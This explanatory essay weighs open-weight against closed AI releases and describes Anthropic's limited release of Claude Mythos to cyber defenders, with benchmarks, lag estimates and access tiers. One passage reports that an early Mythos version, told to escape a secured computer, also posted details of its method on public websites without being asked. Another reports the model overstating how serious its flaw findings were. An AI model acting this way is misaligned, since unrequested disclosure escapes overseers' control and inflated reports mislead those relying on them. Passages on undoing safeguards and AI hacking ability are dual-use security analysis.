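A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep patient records in the building. With a closed model, it has to trust the supplier's promises about what happens to the records. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay in defence of open models, adds that outsiders can look for hidden faults in a downloaded model before they build on it. The developer also cannot change or retire a copy that someone else holds. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts this stability among the benefits of open models, along with safety research that needs the weights.

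People can also adapt a downloaded model to their own needs. AI Frontiers counts more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, though these totals probably include many near-duplicates. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. These small, specialised tools would be of little use to a criminal, and the dispute over open weights is mostly about the largest general models.

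A company that serves a closed model can watch for misuse, close accounts, improve its safety classifiers after a jailbreak and withdraw the model if necessary. A developer loses these controls over any copy that someone downloads, and AISI stresses that the loss is permanent. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training, and may even do so by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it, and standard tests often missed the change.

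Licences are a weak substitute for these controls. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway, according to Özcan and colleagues. Open-weight releases also often omit details about their training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the full account of this data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, so researchers can study the finished models but can't repeat their training.

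### The main models of late 2026

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026. It published the weights in early November on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is in the three-trillion-parameter class and can take in a million tokens at once.

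The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, in late October. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained it in more than 160 languages over roughly two months, using 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. If each chip equals about two and a half H100s, Mistral used slightly less compute than India gave Sarvam for six months. A government programme can therefore supply enough chips to train such a model, but developers also need the money and skill to use them well.

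Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight language model, on 1 December. Amazon (2026) published its scores alongside those of rival models. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved at the first attempt, with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 for comparison.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public programming test (DeepSWE) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 71.3 |
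| Public science test (Terminal-Bench Science) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 61.2 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 85.3 |
| Amazon's private, very long tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 60.1 |

Two of the open models beat Claude on the public programming test, but Claude was well ahead of all three on Amazon's private tasks, which Amazon keeps out of training data. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to how a model will perform on unfamiliar work. Amazon's tests may happen to suit Ergo, but that would not explain why Claude solved three times as many of the very long tasks.

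### How far behind they are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days. An open-weight model's lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, which put it about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese one.

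The lag at release has not shrunk steadily. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Other methods give longer lags. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can handle. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that a US government evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026. These estimates compare open models with closed ones that people can test. Companies also have stronger models they haven't released, so open models are further behind the true frontier than these estimates show.

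For safety, the lag in hacking ability matters more than the average lag. AISI found that the best open models of spring and early summer 2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, found a similar lag with a newer model, GLM-5.3.

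AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. The simulation had no defenders or alarms, so this is evidence of a threat to small, badly protected networks rather than to a bank's. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

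AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download similar ones. The same reasoning is behind giving vetted defenders a closed model first.

### Available and accessible

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of global policy, has argued for years that classifying models as "open" or "closed" is too crude. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of release, from models kept inside the company to those that are fully public. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) also distinguishes available models from accessible ones. A model is available if people can obtain it, and accessible if they can also afford to run it, have an interface they can use, and find it useful for their purposes, for example because it knows their language.

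By this standard, a free download can be less accessible than a closed chatbot. A parameter normally takes two bytes of memory. Developers can round parameters to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, but a trillion-parameter model still needs 500 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so holding the model takes at least seven of them. The text it reads and writes needs more memory.

The table gives the result of this calculation for each of the three models, and the price of using each one on a company's servers. The prices come from CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026), TrustList's *Ergo*, and Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

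| Model | Parameters | Memory at half a byte each | 80 GB chips | Hosted price per million tokens read / written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | 7 | $0.70 / $2.10 |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 7 | $1 / $3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | almost 3 trillion | up to 1,500 GB | up to 19 | $2 / $10 |

Real files can be larger. TrustList lists the smallest version of Ergo that Amazon published at 626 gigabytes, which would nearly fill eight H100s, and the full version at 2.22 terabytes, which would need 28. Even a version of Mistral Large 4 compressed to a quarter of a byte per parameter needs a computer with about 512 gigabytes of memory, according to CodeReport Global, whereas an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32.

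These models need far less calculation than their size suggests. Mistral Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its parameters, less than 5%, for each token. But the next token may need different ones, so all of them have to be in memory. A lone user therefore pays for a lot of memory that sits mostly idle, while a company with thousands of customers can spread the cost among them.

If a clinic's staff have Ergo read two million tokens a day and write half a million, this costs $3.50 a day at Amazon's prices. Renting eight H100s at $2.50 an hour each costs $480 a day, whether or not anyone uses them. About 137 such clinics would have to share the chips for renting to be as cheap, assuming the chips could handle the load. A clinic might still pay more to keep its records private, but most would be better off with a smaller model or a hosted one.

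Much of the use of open models goes through hosting companies. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one American host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Users of a hosted model can lose service just as ChatGPT subscribers can, but another host can offer the same model if the licence permits it. Mistral's licence restricts this, since companies that sell access to Large 4 need a separate agreement. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, so running it elsewhere may be difficult at first.

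The obstacles that keep out a rural clinic also keep out some people who would misuse a model. Solaiman points out that fewer people can work with a very large model, whether they are researchers or harmful users. Models that are easy to use admit more of both. A man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump building in January 2025 had worked on his plans with ChatGPT, a closed model that anyone can use without technical skill. The cost of hardware does little to stop organised criminals, though, since $480 a day is a small expense for a gang that extorts companies.

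### Distillation

Leicht attributes part of the success of developers such as DeepSeek to distillation, in which a developer collects worked solutions from another company's model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. This can save much of the cost of research, because a developer working alone has to discover by trial and error how to make a model good at, for example, long programming jobs.

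The teacher model's solutions are cheap compared with the research behind them. Willison gives Kimi K3.1 Pro's price as half that of Claude Opus 5.5, which implies that Claude's output costs about $20 per million tokens. At that price, a million solutions of 5,000 tokens each would cost $100,000. The student model still needs its own basic training on thousands of chips. The solutions also show only what the teacher can already do, so distillation is better for catching up with the teacher than for overtaking it.

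Leading developers' terms of service generally forbid customers to train competing models on the output. Developers pay for the research, and a rival who copies a model this way gets much of the result for the price of the tokens. The ban also has a safety purpose, because safety classifiers run outside the model and don't pass to a model trained on its output, which may acquire the original's abilities without its protections. But enforcement can hurt legitimate users, because a researcher who collects thousands of answers to study a model looks much like a competitor who collects them to copy it. Anthropic's abandoned policy of quietly giving some users worse answers had this problem.

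The case for allowing distillation fits Zuckerberg's view that a monopoly on advanced AI is the greatest danger. If rivals can learn from each new model, no developer stays alone at the frontier for long. Distillation also produces small models that run cheaply, and AI Frontiers lists it as one way specialists can adapt AI to health care or public administration. Defenders can add that developers trained the original models on other people's writing, often without asking, which weakens their claim to control what others learn from those models. The safety objection still applies, whether or not developers have a moral right to their models' output.

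It is hard to tell how much distillation contributes, because outsiders cannot see the training data. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, calls that model "somewhat distilled" and thinks its benchmark scores overstate its ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why it did so much worse at hacking. A plausible reason is that closed models refuse most requests for attacks, so a model trained on their answers has few examples to learn from. If so, safeguards on closed models would also slow open models' progress at hacking.

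The delay may not last long. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, and that K3.1 Pro solved 81% three months later. Moonshot attributes the new model's overall gains to far more reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error.

### Evidence of misuse

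The best evidence that criminals use open models comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In early November 2026, its officials expected a surge in attacks but said experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It gave two main causes: the spread of software originally meant for authorised security testing, and cheap access to AI through either capable open models or illegal resellers of closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

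The agency hears directly from organisations that have been attacked, so its account is good evidence that the rise is real, but it is much weaker evidence about open weights. The NCSC did not say how many attacks there were, or how many involved an open model rather than a resold closed one. It also said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their tools did nothing a typical attacker could not already do, though AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

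Open models may help attackers most by being cheap. In AISI's tests, one long attempt on the simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far than Claude, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the same money. An attacker who tries thousands of badly protected targets and needs to break into only a few may be better off with a cheap, mediocre model.

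In biology, tests of models alone are more alarming than tests of people using them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions and solving problems in laboratory work. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

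The trial found no overall benefit from AI, but only nine people in the two groups succeeded, so it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and the models used are now more than a year old. The British study of medical advice found a similar gap between the information a model could give and what people got out of it. Neither result would be very reassuring if a newer model could guide a novice through each step and detect mistakes.

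Both sides of the debate over open weights cite the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 with contributions from experts in 30 countries. Özcan and colleagues cite it as a warning about open weights, and describe a broad consensus that future models will probably give people of average expertise significant help with pathogens as well as cyberattacks. AI Frontiers cites the report's finding that AI's real-world effect on attempts to make pandemic pathogens remained unclear. These claims are compatible because the first is a forecast and the second describes what researchers had observed by then. The NCSC's account has since provided some of the missing evidence on cyberattacks, but there is nothing comparable for biology.

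### Tiers or openness by default

Özcan and colleagues want developers to be allowed to release a model's weights only after showing that it is safe. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeded an agreed danger threshold but was valuable to science, only verified researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to health data. Others could experiment with the model in a controlled environment without obtaining the weights. AI safety institutes would develop the tests and thresholds with experts in fields such as biosecurity. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of open access.

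Critics of the present arrangement object that each company decides for itself how to release its models. In 2025, Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek let anyone download an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on some general benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure dangerous abilities, so the two models may not have been equally risky, and there was no common test that could have compared their risks.

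AI Frontiers would permit open release unless there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It argues that society can also stop harm at other points, for example when a criminal tries to move money or buy dangerous materials. It warns that if companies keep their best models closed based on speculation, everyone else will have to rent an essential tool from a few firms, which it calls "digital feudalism". It does not support releasing every model, and would if necessary require frontier developers to commission independent tests and document their reasons before publishing weights.

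The two sides are therefore closer on testing than their language suggests. But when the tests are inconclusive, Özcan and colleagues would hold the weights back, while AI Frontiers would publish them. Delay hurts a university that needs the model now, but the developer can end a delay at any time and can't take back weights it has published. This favours waiting when the possible harm is very large, provided the wait produces evidence and doesn't continue just because nobody wants to be responsible for ending it.

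Some developers already wait a little before releasing a model's weights. Mistral offered Large 4 through its own service for about three weeks while security specialists and governments tested it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral also used the time for more training, which raised the model's scores in cyber defence. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the wait was twelve days. The British and American institutes published their first results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's planned release of the weights. They found that the model's safeguards permitted attacks, but there was no agreed threshold for delaying the release because of such a finding.

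### What a release adds

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what would have happened without it. Criminals already have older open models, stolen accounts and human accomplices, so it is a mistake to blame a new model for everything people do with it. It is equally a mistake to assume that the new model adds nothing. A simple version of the calculation is:

added harm = extra harm per month × months until attackers could get an equivalent model anyway

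Suppose a new open model would cause $20 million of extra harm a month, and a rival will publish an equally capable one in three months. Releasing the model now would add $60 million of harm. If an equivalent were already available, the release would add almost none, however dangerous both models are.

Moonshot says it removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data so that the model would not be better at them than models people can already download. Moonshot reports that on its own hacking test, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%, and a version of K3.1 Pro trained with the material solved 90.5%. On this test, the released model was less capable than one attackers could already download, while the unfiltered version would have set a new high for open models. The test covers only one part of an attack, and K3.1 Pro might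 still help attackers more than existing open models do at other stages, such as planning a long operation. But the example suggests that a developer can limit marginal risk without withholding a model, though the model becomes somewhat less useful to defenders.

If an equivalent model already exists, publishing another adds little risk but also little benefit for most users. Mistral Large 4 scored below the open GLM-5.3 on six of the seven coding tests in Amazon's comparison, so its general programming ability probably added little for attackers or defenders. It may add more for Europeans who want a European supplier or better support for their languages, and those benefits do not help attackers. A release of this kind is easy to defend under either policy.

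AI Frontiers uses marginal risk to defend openness more generally, arguing in August 2025 that even the best models gave malicious people only negligible advantages. That argument is no longer convincing for cyberattacks, though the NCSC's mention of illegal resellers supports part of it, since attackers would still have another source if every open model were closed. The approach of Özcan and colleagues could be too strict, because a threshold based only on what a model can do might block a release that adds no danger while similar older models stay online.

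Judging each release only against the previous one can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If ten developers in turn publish models that each raise expected harm by 10%, each can call its contribution small, but the total becomes 2.6 times what it was at the start. Regulators could avoid this by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, such as the beginning of the year, and by counting what defenders have repaired since then. In cybersecurity, those repairs may offset some of the increase. In biology, the first model that enabled novices to make a dangerous pathogen would add an enormous risk in a single release, and people would have had no experience with earlier models to prepare them for it. The case for withholding weights is therefore much stronger for a model that might do this than for one that writes software slightly better than its predecessor.

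## The limited release of Claude Mythos to cyber defenders

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can choose who uses it and admit more people later. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, from the public because the model was so good at breaking into software. It gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, far faster than people repaired them.

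### What the tests found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked Mythos Preview in a short prompt to find a security flaw, and let it read and run the code by itself. The model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that searched OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total.

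An attacker who knows of a flaw still needs an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. Epoch AI considers the model a major advance at writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues had it attack flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to write an exploit overnight and had one the next morning.

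According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, almost every success against Firefox used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already repaired, and the test left out several of the browser's other defences. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, a job that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed in a simulation of industrial control systems and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted software.

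Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that, within weeks, a newer version completed both of the British institute's simulated attacks, including one that no model had completed before.

### Who got the model and on what terms

Anthropic's main worry was that Mythos Preview could build complete attacks as well as find flaws (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). The company's safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model from the public.

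Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business; the hardware companies Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, enough for at least 5,000 searches as large as the one of OpenBSD. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

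Anthropic monitored partners for misuse, such as building self-spreading malware, but did not block their requests, because defenders often need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw matters. Safety therefore depended heavily on Anthropic choosing trustworthy partners and on those partners protecting their accounts.

Choosing customers carefully does not reduce risks inside the company. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. In one test, researchers told an early version to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

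### How a head start works

Carlini and colleagues compare Mythos Preview with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to see what makes it crash. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared they would help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they also became a standard tool for defenders. The researchers expect AI to favour defenders eventually too, because developers will be able to remove flaws before releasing code. They accept that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly.

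Giving defenders a head start should shorten that dangerous period. Defenders use the new model to search important software for flaws, and experts confirm what it finds and tell the software's maintainers. The maintainers write repairs, called patches, and users install them. The developer can then let more people use the model, because many of the flaws that the new users might have exploited are gone.

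The limited release works only if enough users install the patches before attackers get a model of similar ability. There seems to be ample time to do this for a single flaw. Anthropic reports that a serious flaw takes an average of two weeks to patch, and the software industry usually waits about 45 more days before publishing the details. If experts first take two weeks to confirm the flaw, the whole process takes about 73 days. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

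When there are thousands of flaws to fix, most have to wait, and the length of the queue matters more than the time each repair takes. Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Mythos Preview built exploits for known flaws that many users had not yet patched. A hospital that is slow to install updates may be in more danger just after a patch comes out than it was before.

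The plan also depends on including the right defenders. A small group can protect many people, because a fix to Windows or Linux reaches users everywhere. But Microsoft won't search for flaws in the software that runs a regional hospital's scanners or a small bank's payment system. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools.

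### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), from 22 May, says the partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Companies like these can repair their own code quickly. Anthropic did not publish the total number of flaws the partners had fixed.

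Progress was much slower in open-source software, where volunteers often do the repairs. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The May figures below for reports and repairs come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The later figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | About 1 September 2026 |
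|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws, all levels of severity | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,550 |
| Confirmed repaired | 97 | 202 (421 on Anthropic's dashboard) |

By Garrity's count, maintainers had repaired about 40 flaws a month since the project began. At that rate, repairing the 2,096 flaws that Anthropic had reported but not yet confirmed as fixed would take more than four years. If Anthropic's dashboard is right, it would take about two years. Both periods are far longer than the head start, though many of these flaws are minor and repairs may speed up.

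The delay came from people, not the model. Experts checked most of the serious flaws before Anthropic reported them, because maintainers were already receiving many worthless AI-written bug reports. Anthropic sent unchecked findings to maintainers who asked for them, 1,129 by 22 May. Other maintainers asked it to slow down. Waiting also has a drawback, since Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had repaired before Anthropic reported them.

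Garrity, whose company sells data on software flaws, also shows that the model exaggerated how serious its findings were. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. In Anthropic's own checks in May, only 62% of the supposedly serious flaws that experts reviewed were both real and serious. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that so little had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but that doesn't justify the inconsistent totals in its three public records of its findings.

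Anthropic's May update also contains a good argument for wider access. Its public product Claude Security, which then ran on the weaker Opus 4.7, had helped companies fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These flaws may have been less serious than those Mythos found, but the companies owned the code and could fix it at once. A weaker model may do more good than a stronger one if its users can fix the flaws it finds right away, while the stronger model's reports wait in a queue.

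### How soon others caught up

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI credits the two models with some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, although the newer version of Mythos did better in its tests. CAISI reports that by August, four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated company attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. CAISI tested American models with their safeguards switched off, but public users would still have to get past those safeguards to carry out such an attack.

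Downloadable models were the greater danger to the plan. In mid-June, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reports that tests by the security company Semgrep found it roughly comparable to Mythos at finding certain flaws. This drew attention in Washington, where officials were still arguing over how Anthropic should release its next models, according to *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026). In July, a fuller evaluation by CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Mythos Preview had far outperformed.

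Both results can be right, because finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. In July, CAISI also tested Z.ai's Chinese rival Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never took full control, while the most capable models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. If so, an open model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have been expected between August and November. Moonshot's reported results for October are consistent with this: Kimi K3.1 Pro did far better on the company's own exploit test than Kimi K3 had three months earlier. Because that test was different from CAISI's, it can't show exactly when the head start ended, but the head start was probably closer to six months than twelve. British officials reported that AI-assisted attacks had been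 rising since September.

### Widening access

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the release to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later, Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public, but it passed questions on some subjects, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity restrictions, and Anthropic offered it first to Glasswing partners, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* reports. The public had waited nine weeks for most of the new abilities. A US government order then interrupted access to both models.

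In August, Anthropic made the restricted abilities of Mythos 5 available to business customers without giving them direct access to the model. Customers could have it search their own code through Claude Security, but they received only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when a user can talk to the model directly and steer it towards an attack. This arrangement suits a company that wants its code checked but is less useful to a researcher with an unusual question.

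### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI released its main model to everyone but varied how much the model would help with hacking, depending on the user. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, people who prove their identity and defensive purpose get fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. With default access, GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. For a vetted defender, it wrote one to use on a test system but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, would also run the exploit against a live website. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

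In May, OpenAI made these levels part of a larger security initiative called Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes the initiative as more open than Anthropic's approach but still carefully restricted. The two companies' systems have since become much more alike. The table shows their rules in late 2026, as given by OpenAI and in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

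| Tier | Who may apply | Permitted work | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Organisations and individuals | Reviewing code, studying malware, testing patches | Identity; individuals also need a physical security key |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems, building exploits | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organisations and individuals | Confirming flaws, studying malware, responding to attacks | Identity and account security |
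| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems, building exploits | Proof of professional work, background checks |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attacks that test power grids and similar systems | Review together with the US government |

An independent researcher now gets more from Anthropic than from OpenAI, although Anthropic was the stricter company in April. Anthropic's lowest tier includes Mythos 5.2, its newest restricted model, with looser safeguards for defensive work. OpenAI's lowest tier loosens the safeguards on some older models but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, its best model. Only organisations in Daybreak Red get fewer refusals from Astra.

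Anthropic is also clearer than OpenAI about whom it will admit. For example, a testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access by showing that it was recently credited with finding a flaw, and a small firm without such proof can send certificates and a client reference. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether an applicant can strengthen the wider security community, which is much harder for an outsider to judge. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

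### Allies and small firms left out

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons to grant access in stages, but asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what someone can do after being refused. It contrasts the European Union's AI Act, which sets out in law when officials may examine a model, with a June 2026 US executive order that gives the government voluntary early access to models above a classified threshold.

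Every launch partner in Glasswing was American. RUSI warns that countries left outside will put more money into their own models or rely on Chinese open-weight ones, as Singapore has done by building its national programme on Alibaba's Qwen. A German hospital still benefited when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repaired software it used. But Germany had no say in which software took priority, and nobody had to look for flaws in programs used only there. The June expansion reduced this problem but gave foreign governments no right to take part.

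RUSI also fears that attention to frontier models distracts from ordinary precautions such as secure logins and resistance to phishing. This is a fair point, and it applies to broad access too, since Mythos won't do much to protect a clinic with a weak password.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, objects that restricted access leaves out smaller companies and every defender the developer did not select. It argues that if a bank and a criminal have the same model, the bank has the advantage because it can search its own source code. This is true of a bank that writes its own software and has staff to repair it. A small bank that buys its software can find a flaw and still have to wait for the seller to fix it, while a criminal can use the flaw at once.

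R Street adds that restrictions achieve little because attackers already have capable open models. It cites tests by the security company Aisle in which all eight models, some small and cheap, detected a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's ability. But Aisle gave them the relevant code, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the right place in a large program. The CAISI results also show that open models were still much worse at building exploits in July. R Street's argument was therefore weak in April, when the gap in exploit-building was wide, and became stronger as the gap narrowed. A defender who gained access only in October may have had little or no lead over attackers using open models.

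### A private company's choice

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Several of the chosen partners had business ties with the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early use of Mythos could help them win customers from competitors that had to wait. This doesn't show that Anthropic chose unfairly, since these companies also run or protect an enormous amount of software, but outsiders couldn't check whether a less well-connected firm deserved a place more.

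Anthropic could reply that releasing the model to everyone would also have been a private company's choice, and would have exposed people who had no say in it. Someone had to decide quickly, and no public body had a procedure ready. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation with members from government and industry might eventually take over this kind of work.

Such a body could start, for example, by ranking software by how many people depend on it and how badly a failure would hurt them. It could also reserve places for small maintainers and countries without a large software industry, and hear appeals. The October criteria improve on the private invitations of April, but a rejected applicant's only recourse is to apply again to the same company after seven days.

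### Leicht's forecast and the releases since

In May 2026, Leicht used the Mythos release to argue that security fears, scarce compute and the US government's wish for control would together make access to frontier AI selective. He expected a new model to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to companies that had passed strict checks. Everyone else would get it a few months later, mostly through products that limited what they could do with it.

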